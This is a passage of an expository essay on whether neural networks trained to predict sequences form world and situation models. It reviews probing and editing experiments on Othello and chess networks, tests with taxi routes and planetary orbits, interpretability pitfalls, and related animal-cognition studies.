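Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the moves, such as E3, with no information about the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on games it had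 not seen in training.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network with random settings. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the probe results did not impress her, because a powerful enough nonlinear probe could work out the board from a compressed list of moves. The same probes failed on an untrained network, which partly answers her objection. But the trained network might have stored the list in a form that was easier for the probes to use.

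The editing experiment is harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity alone. On boards that no legal game can reach, the adjustment reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The training games contained no such boards, so the network could not have learned which moves usually follow them.

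Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work after all if discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, instead of "black" and "white". A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. Recovering a disc's colour from its ownership therefore requires an exclusive-or with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can compute. With the new labels, a linear probe read 99.6% of the squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75% for colours.

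The simpler code also made editing simpler. The activity x at each layer is a list of 512 numbers, and so is the direction p that the probe associates with, say, "mine" on square C4. To make a disc on C4 "mine", Nanda and colleagues replaced x with

x′ = x + αp

where α sets the strength of the change. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02. Mitchell reports that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the findings and failed.

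One of the controls was poor, however. On an untrained network, the linear probes of Nanda and colleagues were right about only 35% of squares. A probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time, so theirs cannot have been getting much out of the activity. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a more demanding comparison. He trained predictors on simple summaries of the moves, such as who placed each disc, without working out which discs had changed colour. These already achieved an accuracy of 0.80 for colours. He then asked how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

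(probe's accuracy − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80)

For a linear probe of colours with an accuracy of 0.74, this gives −0.30. The probe does worse than a predictor that ignores captures, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks them. For "mine" and "yours", the simple summaries reach 0.81 and the linear probe reaches 0.99, which closes about nine-tenths of the gap. The main finding therefore holds under a much harder control than the original.

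### The same methods in chess

The Othello results came from artificial games. When Li's group trained a network on about 130,000 games between people, it learned less well, and editing its internal board worked poorly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this was too few games. He trained networks on 16 million human chess games, written as text, to predict one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. When it played against a chess program, all 100 games he checked had diverged from every training game by the tenth turn.

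A linear probe classified each square into one of 13 categories, since a square can be empty or hold any of six kinds of piece in either colour. It classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the trained network and 74.7% in an untrained one. The second figure shows that much of a chess board is predictable without following the game.

To test whether the network used its internal board, Karvonen removed a piece from that board that the network was about to move, leaving the text of the game unchanged. He then sampled five moves each time. With the edit, 92% of the moves were legal on the board without the piece, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The edit was imprecise, and in one example removing a pawn on C2 also blurred the network's representation of the other pawns.

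The network also represented the players' skill. A probe could tell strong players from weak ones in 90.5% of cases, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. When Karvonen added the direction for high skill to the network's activity, its win rate against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. He suggests that the network had treated the random opening as a sign of weak players and continued the game accordingly. If so, its situation model included the players' skill as well as the state of the board.

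A network can represent the present position without working out what will follow. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, internally represents the best future moves, and that in some positions these representations are crucial to its choice. Evidence of looking ahead is weaker for Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) retrained seven language models on the game. After training on all the artificial games, the models made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time when asked for one move, but between about 3% and 6% when asked for two in a row.

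### A board computed by many small rules

The probes and edits don't show how the Othello network works out the board. In mid-2024 a group of student researchers published a blog post called *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*. According to Mitchell, they found that the network relies on many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. One neuron, a single unit of the network, follows roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as that player's.

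The rule is often right, because a disc on A4 can capture the discs beside it. But it ignores who owned B4. If the player already owned B4, the new disc captures nothing in that row, and C4 may still belong to the opponent. Other rules then have to outweigh the mistake. The students conjectured that the network's near-perfect board comes from adding up many such rules.

Later work supports part of this description. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity with a short rule made of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, which helps to turn the board into legal moves. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their rules, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed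 the neurons instead.

Singh and colleagues also switched off only the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to H3 legal. A move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% where a different pattern did. Both figures exclude squares near the centre, where the effect was less specific. The tenfold difference suggests that the neurons do what their rules describe. But the probability usually did not collapse, so the network must have other ways of finding the same move. They also mention separate research on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board and do not follow local rules.

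Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of a second method of finding legal moves. From about the 30th move, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet when they edited the network's internal board in late positions, its predictions still changed to match, with only 0.11 errors on average. The network apparently uses both the board and the shortcut.

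Whether so many rules amount to a model depends on what we expect the model to do. Suppose the system beside the line of five positions has ten separate instructions, one for each combination of number and move, such as "if the number is 20 and the move is right, store 30", instead of a general instruction to add or subtract 10. It will track the counter through a game of any length, and changing its stored number will change all its later answers, so its situation model of the counter is as good as the original system's. But if someone extends the line to 100 positions, the original system needs only a new upper limit, while this one needs 190 more instructions.

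The heuristics in the Othello network seem to be a similar case. They produce a single representation of the board, which the network uses to choose moves even on boards that cannot occur. That representation is a situation model, even though the process that creates it is untidy. But the heuristics are a poor substitute for a world model of Othello, because they do not represent its rules in a form that would carry over to boards of other sizes. Mitchell gives the example of a 10 × 10 board, on which a person who knows the rules could play at once. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes from the experiments with probes that the network systematically understands both the game and the position, but the evidence is much better for the position than for the game.

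It may be unfair to expect the network to apply the rules as a player does. A player updates the board after each move and uses the updated board for the next one. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this type cannot do this, because it would need one layer for every move, and it has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. The network has to work out the board from the whole list of moves every time, and many rules running in parallel may be a sensible way to do that.

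Changing one square of the board represented inside the network would help to distinguish a model from a collection of rules. If the rules share a single board, the change should affect every move that depends on that square, whereas if each rule has its own version of the board, the effects should be inconsistent. The low error rates after edits favour a shared board. Another approach is to change the game, and Keyon Vafa and colleagues did something similar by retraining Othello networks on new tasks.

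Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two versions of the game at once. In one variant, only the outermost trapped discs change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear. Probes trained on ordinary Othello worked almost as well for editing the network's code for the board in these variants as probes trained on the variants themselves. In a further version, the researchers kept the rules but scrambled the names of the moves. The network's codes for the two boards then had a similarity of only 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. After the best possible rotation of one code onto the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random codes.

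So the network's way of representing a board does not depend much on the rules that change the board or on the names of the moves, which makes it look less like a by-product of particular move sequences. However, Chawla and colleagues trained each network on 20 million games of each version, so their results do not show that a network could apply a new rule without extensive training.

### Features in language models

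Researchers studying a network trained on Othello know what to look for because the rules determine the correct board. Most of what people write about has no comparable standard. One way to find features without one is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's activity from a small number of active features, drawn from a very large set. People then examine which texts or pictures activate each feature and name it.

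Researchers at Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in this way. Amplifying it made Claude 3 Sonnet claim to be the bridge, which shows that the feature can influence the output, but the amplification pushed the feature far outside its usual range. The experiment is also less precise than the Othello edits, because the altered board determined exactly which moves should become legal, whereas nothing about a bridge implies that a chatbot should claim to be one. A feature for a bridge is only one ingredient of a situation model, which would also have to represent, for example, who is standing on the bridge and which way they are walking.

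Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for something closer to a model of how the world works. They asked whether language models internally separate events that are probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. For two of these categories, they took pairs of sentences that differed only in the crucial words and subtracted the model's activity for one sentence from its activity for the other. The average of these differences is a direction,

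v = average of (r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the activities for the two sentences of a pair. Given a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along v.

They found the directions with one set of sentences and tested them on others. The original impossible events broke laws of physics, such as baking a cake in a freezer, while some of the new ones broke laws of biology. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence, and better than random directions. According to Neuroscience News' *How AI "Brain States" Decode Reality*, the directions separated improbable from impossible events with about 85% accuracy. Results for smaller models were mixed.

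Some of the sentences were designed to mislead a system that relies on word associations. In "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", for example, "microscope" fits the topic better than "traveler", but only "traveler" makes a sensible sentence. Sentence probabilities were systematically misleading in these cases, but the directions were not. Pairs such as "the teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so a method that ignored word order could not tell them apart.

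The directions also matched people's uncertainty. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, include these:

| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
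| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguishes these events, but the model contains information that does. This is good evidence that the model represents more than how likely a sentence is.

There is less evidence that the model uses the directions, and Lepori and colleagues call it preliminary. When they added the direction for impossible events to a smaller Gemma model, it completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "telescope" and "microscope" instead of "tape measure" and "ruler". Other attempts failed, and another model steered towards inconceivable events still wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat. On average, the steered texts became less likely as the direction changed from improbable to inconceivable, as expected. However, the researchers compared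 them only with unsteered text, so an arbitrary disturbance of the same size might also produce odd sentences.

In a Brown University press release, Lepori says there is some evidence that the models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". A world model should allow a system to sort events into possible and impossible, but a system could do this without representing why fire does not cool a drink. Lepori and colleagues propose testing whether the same directions recognise many different violations of physics. A stricter test would change the situation, for example by describing a refrigerator powered by a flame, and check whether cooling a drink with fire is still classed as impossible.

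When probing a language model, it is especially important to check how much can be predicted from the text alone. One study used probes to read users' age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activity, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg found that a predictor using only counts of short word sequences in the conversations achieved 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy is weak evidence that the chatbot has a model of the user.

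A study of probes that detect whether statements are true did better on the same check. It trained the probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on translations between Spanish and English. On the translations, Garg's word-counting predictor was right about half the time, no better than guessing, while the published probes reached 0.97. Wording that gives away the answer in one subject rarely does so in another, so testing a probe on a different subject is a good way to rule out such clues.

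### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported that parts of its brain responded, because the analysis didn't account for the number of regions it tested. If an analysis tests 50,000 small regions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 50 will seem to respond by chance.

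Méloux and colleagues argue that research on the insides of networks can produce false findings, like the apparent brain activity that a scan once showed in a dead salmon. They gave 300 film reviews to an untrained version of BERT with random settings. A probe could still use the network's activity to classify the reviews as positive or negative better than chance. Different words produce different activity even in a random network, so a probe can learn that traces of certain words go with bad reviews. But someone who looked only at the probe's score might conclude that the network represented the reviewer's opinion.

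They also report that sparse autoencoders can find seemingly meaningful features in random networks. A feature that responds to one recognisable topic is therefore weak evidence by itself, so the amplification of the bridge feature matters, even though it was crude.

Interventions don't solve every problem either. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof that existing methods for matching a network to an algorithm by intervening on the network can, in general, find a match even in a random network. This can happen if the translation between network and algorithm is flexible enough, for the same reason that a clever enough translation can find a board in a list of moves. The Othello edits with "mine" and "yours" are much less open to this objection, because they add one fixed direction for each square and label.

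One safeguard is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network, as the Othello and chess studies did for their probes. Méloux and colleagues consider this a very low bar, because a trained network can also support several incompatible explanations. Suppose it has two pathways, A and B, and either is enough to produce the right answer. One researcher disables everything except A, finds that the network still works, and reports A as the mechanism. Another does the same with B. A third disables only A, sees no change, and concludes that A does nothing. None of them has described the whole mechanism, even though each experiment was done correctly. Méloux and colleagues report that exhaustive searches of very small networks have found many such rival explanations.

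Different descriptions of the same system conflict only if they imply different results for the same intervention. The Othello network can compute its board with local rules and also use that board to choose moves, just as a calculator can be both a set of switches and a device for adding.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers specify which questions about the network an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. For a claim about an Othello board, researchers might require that a linear probe can read each square, that edits to the network's representation of the board produce matching changes in the moves it predicts as legal, and that the average number of errors stays below some limit. They should also report how uncertain the result is, since an explanation that scores only slightly better than its rivals may score worse on new data.

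The Othello studies are not a good example of this procedure. Linear probes failed with the labels "black" and "white", and Nanda and colleagues then succeeded with different ones. A researcher who is free to keep relabelling a network's states will eventually find labels that fit by chance. But labels that fit by chance would probably not also have worked for games outside the probes' training data, for erasing discs as well as changing their owner, for a network that learned chess from human games, and for variants of Othello that nobody had invented when the labels were chosen.

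## Whether systems that predict well can use what they learned on new problems

A probe can show that a network's activity contains a board position, and editing that activity can show that the position affects the network's next move. Neither shows whether the network could use the position for a new task. Someone who knows the layout of a town can find another way home when roadworks close her usual street, but someone who has only memorised a series of turns cannot. New problems of this kind are therefore a natural test of whether a system has an inner model.

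### Tolman's rats

The psychologist Edward Tolman used such a test in the 1940s and discussed it in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). His group trained 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a runway with several right-angled turns to some food. The experimenters then blocked the runway and added 18 straight paths that fanned out from the platform. One of these led almost exactly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 took this one, compared with about 4 expected by chance. A rat that had learned only a chain of turns would have had no reason to prefer that path, so Tolman concluded that the animals had learned a map of the area.

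Later experimenters have rarely repeated the result. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments with rats, monkeys and people, including the original. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32% they preferred a path next to the blocked one, and rats did so even in a maze where that path led away from the food.

The successes may also have simpler explanations. A rat can add up its own movements to get the direction of the food without representing anything else about the room. The rats in Tolman's experiment could also have headed for the room's only lamp, which stood behind the food, though rats in later experiments did not usually do this. Bennett (1996) argued in *Do animals have cognitive maps?* that because of such alternatives, nobody had conclusively shown that any animal has a map in Tolman's sense. Delmore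 (2025) adds in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that reading Tolman's article in the light of later psychology badly distorts its meaning.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. In one replication, 53% of the rats never settled on a path, perhaps because the new maze frightened them. In a virtual version for people, three groups took the shortcut at different rates, even though all of them could point to the goal. So a subject can have the relevant knowledge and not use it in the test. Networks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with what the test is meant to measure.

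### Taxi routes and detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) put neural networks in a similar position. They generated routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and wrote each route as a string of directions, such as "east, north, north". Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic, and some from random walks through the streets. Without seeing a map, each network learned to predict the next direction from the start, the destination and the directions so far.

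The networks did well by the usual standards. Almost all the turns they ranked highest were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection at least 91% of the time. When the researchers asked for routes between pairs of intersections that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

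Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why legal moves are weak evidence of a model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, and may choose any column that is not full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will almost always make a legal move. If every height from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, the share of boards with no full column is

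(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

The program cannot make a mistake on those boards. Two very different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a test of only the next move will not distinguish them.

A network with a model of the streets must treat different histories alike if they lead to the same state. A driver who goes one block north and then one block east may reach the same corner as a driver who goes east and then north, and both then have the same routes available. The network must also distinguish different states. Two corners may both allow a turn north, but if the street ends after two blocks from the first corner and after three from the second, "north, north, north" is possible only from the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two states that are not equivalent, some sequence is possible from only one of them, though it may be long.

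The researchers took two routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination, to test the first requirement, compression. They sampled 30 continuations of one route and checked whether the network also accepted them after the other, meaning it gave every turn a probability above 1%. A single rejection counted as a failure. They tested the second requirement, distinction, by taking two different states and comparing the continuations that the network accepted from only one of them with those actually possible from only one. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

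| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks almost always distinguished between different places, but half of the time it treated a single place as two. It scored 100% on compression when the researchers considered only the next turn, so the inconsistencies must have appeared further along the route.

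The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They began with the real intersections and added real streets wherever a route used them. When a network gave an impossible direction, they invented a street, choosing the one that fit as many later directions as possible. Even with this generous method, the map from the random-walk network had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers. About a fifth of the routes behind this map were invalid, because the researchers had chosen the start and end points at random instead of using typical taxi rides. But when they inserted random errors into the same share of correct routes, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional slips in following a correct map.

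The detours test whether a network can use what it has learned. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's turn with another legal one and let it continue. A route to the destination always remained. When they replaced 1% of turns at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. It fell to 8% when they replaced 10% of turns, and to zero when they replaced 50%.

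The drop in success when each step had a 1% chance of a detour suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make a trip fail. The training routes averaged about 40 steps, so roughly two-thirds of trips of that length would have had no detour (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67), which is close to the share of trips that succeeded.

However, the random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that the detours caused all the navigation models to fail, but this overstates the random-walk network's failure, since its performance began to suffer only when they replaced three-quarters of its turns. The network can handle detours well and still have a strange map, because the map includes every nonexistent street it ever produced, no matter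 how rarely it would use that street.

Networks trained on Othello showed the same contrast. The one trained on championship games scored zero on compression, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves. The network trained on random games, whose internal board Li and colleagues had read and edited, scored at least 0.98 on all three measures, and 99% of its games stayed legal even with half of its moves replaced. For this network, the behavioural results are consistent with the evidence of an internal board. Vafa told MIT that random play would show a network all the possible moves, including bad ones that champions would never make.

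Some of these networks may have been fragile because they were trained only on the best routes, which gave them few examples of how to continue from anywhere else. Prediction alone cannot explain the fragility, since all the networks learned by predicting the next step. Size does not explain it either. The network trained on simulated traffic had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the random-walk network, but was no more robust than the much smaller one trained on shortest routes.

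### The inductive bias probe

A detour changes the situation but not the task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) went further and gave networks new tasks with only a few examples to learn from. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so a learner's guesses about new cases reveal its inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to assume. Someone who understands chess and sees ten positions labelled "good" or "bad" will look for a rule about the pieces, not the order of the moves.

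The inductive bias probe applies this idea by training a network on new tasks, rather than by reading its activity. The researchers first choose a world model to test for, then create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. For a line of five positions, much like the one with the counter, one dataset might assign the answer 1 to positions 1, 4 and 5, and 0 to the others. The network is given 100 sequences of moves with their answers, but never the positions themselves. After training on each dataset, it has to give answers for other sequences.

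Two measures summarise the results over 100 datasets:

R-IB: how often two inputs get the same answer if they lead to the same state

D-IB: how often two inputs get different answers if they lead to different states

The researchers rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both because a network that always gave the same answer would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB.

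On the line of five positions, each network's top-ranked next move was always legal. Yet a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. An LSTM, an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a state forward, did better, with 0.78 and 0.92. The LSTM's advantage makes sense because the line requires updating a stored position after every move.

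The results for Othello are harder to interpret. A transformer trained on 20 million games had an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. Another that started from random settings and learned only the small datasets had 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures training on Othello had not helped. But it did help with other new tasks. When the researchers trained both networks to tell which colour had more discs on the board, the one that had already learned Othello was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. When the task was to compare black's discs in the top and bottom halves of the board, they scored 97% and 86%.

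Vafa and colleagues stress that networks with better scores on the two measures together also tended to do better on these tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97. This supports using the probe to compare networks, although the study tested only five types. A network with a poor score may still have learned something it can use.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped boards by their legal moves instead of generalising according to the board itself. Two Othello boards can differ in the colours of several discs and still allow the same moves. When the researchers trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it gave frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

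They then calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the transformer, it was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second. It was also lower for the first group in the other four types of network, so all five were more likely to treat two boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves.

This is what one might expect from their training, because a disc that affects none of the legal moves doesn't change the correct prediction at that point in the game. It is also consistent with the finding that probes can read almost every square in similar networks. A network may represent the whole board but, when it has to learn a new task from 100 examples, still rely mainly on the distinctions that its old task rewarded. If so, the networks have a better situation model than the probe suggests, but they don't readily use all of it.

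### Good orbits, bad forces

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would progress from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of planet positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data (R² > 0.9999).

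They then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the researchers provided 1% of the true forces. The network's predictions for the rest were poor, even though it had predicted orbits almost perfectly.

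In a larger test, they trained the network on forces from thousands of solar systems, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and in another, to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). None of the five makes physical sense. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the most similar known cases. The program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

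The five formulas are good evidence that the network did not predict forces by Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had five laws of its own, because the program will find some formula for almost any set of numbers, even one that is mostly error. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because the simple method received the masses directly while the network had to infer them. A planet's mass is hard to infer because it has hardly any effect on the planet's own orbit, although the researchers gave the network two true forces from each system to help.

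But two other results show that the missing masses cannot be the whole explanation. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1, so the masses made no difference, and the network still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal more about both masses, and they again did not recover Newton's law.

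### How the coordinates broke the map

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained orbit network and found a more basic problem. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate token, as a language model treats words. Before training, the network's internal code for bin 3,000 was no more similar to that for bin 3,001 than to that for bin 6,000, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours.

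The network learned the bins' coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from its code, with an R² of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clusters in the network's codes, which captured a planet's rough position but lost most of the detail. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces that depend on the square of the distance. Liu and colleagues allow that the network might have had a better map that a linear probe could not read.

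They studied the problem further with a simpler task, predicting a point that swings back and forth along a line. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore multiplied the error by about 2.5, and offsetting this took about 2.2 times as much data. At larger scales, adding data helped less and less, while cutting the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 helped a lot. But very wide bins make predictions less precise.

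Vafa's group had also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that a network predicting an orbit step by step uses its own predictions as input for the next ones, so small errors build up. With ordinary numbers, the predicted planets soon fell into the sun or flew off into space. Bins limit this buildup because they restrict every prediction to one of a fixed set of positions.

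Liu and colleagues solved this problem by adding a little random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried. The network also didn't have to learn the map, since the input already contained it.

### Two positions or a hundred

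Even then, the network did not represent forces precisely. That changed only when Liu and colleagues limited the number of earlier positions it could use. Newton's laws need just two. If r₀ is the planet's previous position and r₁ its present one, its next position after another short time Δt is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)²

The first part, 2r₁ − r₀, is where the planet would go if it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed. The last part corrects for gravity, where a is the acceleration towards the sun.

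For example, take a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun whose gravity produces an acceleration of 1 at that distance, and let Δt be 0.2. If the planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), then without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

A network that can use 100 earlier positions has another option. It can work out the ellipse on which they lie and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to find out which of these quantities each network represented:

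| Positions the network can use | R² for forces | R² for the shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the network gradually represented ellipses better and forces worse as it gained access to more positions.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the original experiment showed that predicting orbits can never lead a transformer to represent forces. It is a weaker answer to the original question of whether a network could use what it had learned on a new task, because Liu and colleagues did not train their networks on a new task with a few examples. They relied on linear probes, which they acknowledge required knowing in advance what to look for. They also did not change a network's representation of the force to see whether the planet's predicted path would change to match.

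Their orbits were also simpler. All the planets circled the same sun, so the force per unit of mass depended only on position, whereas the suns in the original experiment had different masses. Choosing two positions also built in a good deal of knowledge, since someone who did not already know the form of Newton's laws would have had little reason to do so.

### Kepler's model is still a model

Liu and colleagues describe the network with 100 positions as a curve-fitter that in effect memorises its training data. This seems too dismissive, because an ellipse compactly describes a planet's whole path, and orbits outside the training data are also ellipses. In the terms used for the counter, the network represents the situation with a few numbers and uses them to predict what comes next. Its predictions were also more accurate than those of the force-based network, because noise in a single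 position matters less when there are 99 others.

The two networks should behave differently when something disturbs a planet's orbit. Suppose an asteroid hits the planet and changes its speed. Two positions after the collision are enough to calculate the new speed, so the force-based network should soon predict the new orbit correctly. The other network would have to fit one ellipse to positions from before and after the collision, and would probably get the path wrong for some time. But the force-based network would fail if the sun became 5% heavier. It has learned the pull of one particular sun, and two positions reveal how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly the sun is pulling it. It would need at least a third position to detect the change. Liu and colleagues tested neither case, but the second shows that even a network with an almost perfect representation of force may have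 learned much less than Newton's theory.

Both networks have a model of planetary motion, and each model supports different predictions. Which network counts as understanding the orbits depends on which changes we expect a system to handle, so the question of whether a network has "the" world model is badly posed.

### From small networks to language models

Unlike current language models, these networks are small, and each learned from one kind of sequence. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, while a language model's training data includes Newton's law, derivations of it and many worked examples. A language model can therefore succeed or fail for quite different reasons. GPT-6 Astra clearly used earlier learning on a new problem when it adapted a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four.

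Both of Vafa's studies include small tests of language models. In the first, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same possibilities open, it usually accepted some further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. This inconsistency was not visible in its perfect score on the puzzles.

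In the second, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and asked the models to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the instructions called the numbers "outcomes" and did not mention that they were forces, so a model could know Newton's law and not guess that it applied. Telling the model what the numbers were would remove this problem but would also let it recite a familiar formula. A more revealing test would be to tell the model that the numbers are forces in an imaginary universe with a different law of gravity, and see whether it could work out the law and use it to predict a new orbit.

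## How language models handle described scenes, interventions and counterfactuals

Psychologists developed the idea of a situation model to explain reading, so stories are a natural place to look for one in a language model. A system that has a situation model should change its answers only when the scene changes, while the answers of one that only mimics should also depend on wording that makes no difference to the scene. Researchers have tested this with stories, questions about causes, and games whose rules the system has to discover. The story tests mostly used models that are small or now old, so they are better evidence of how models can go wrong than of what the best ones can do.

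### Who knows where the wine is

Rivière and colleagues use what psychologists call a false-belief task. In the story, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. When David comes back to put out the wine, a reader should expect him to look in the garage, because he does not know that Marta moved it. In a matching version, he watches her move it, so the reader should expect him to look in the fridge. To get both versions right, the reader has to keep track of where David thinks the wine is as well as where it actually is.

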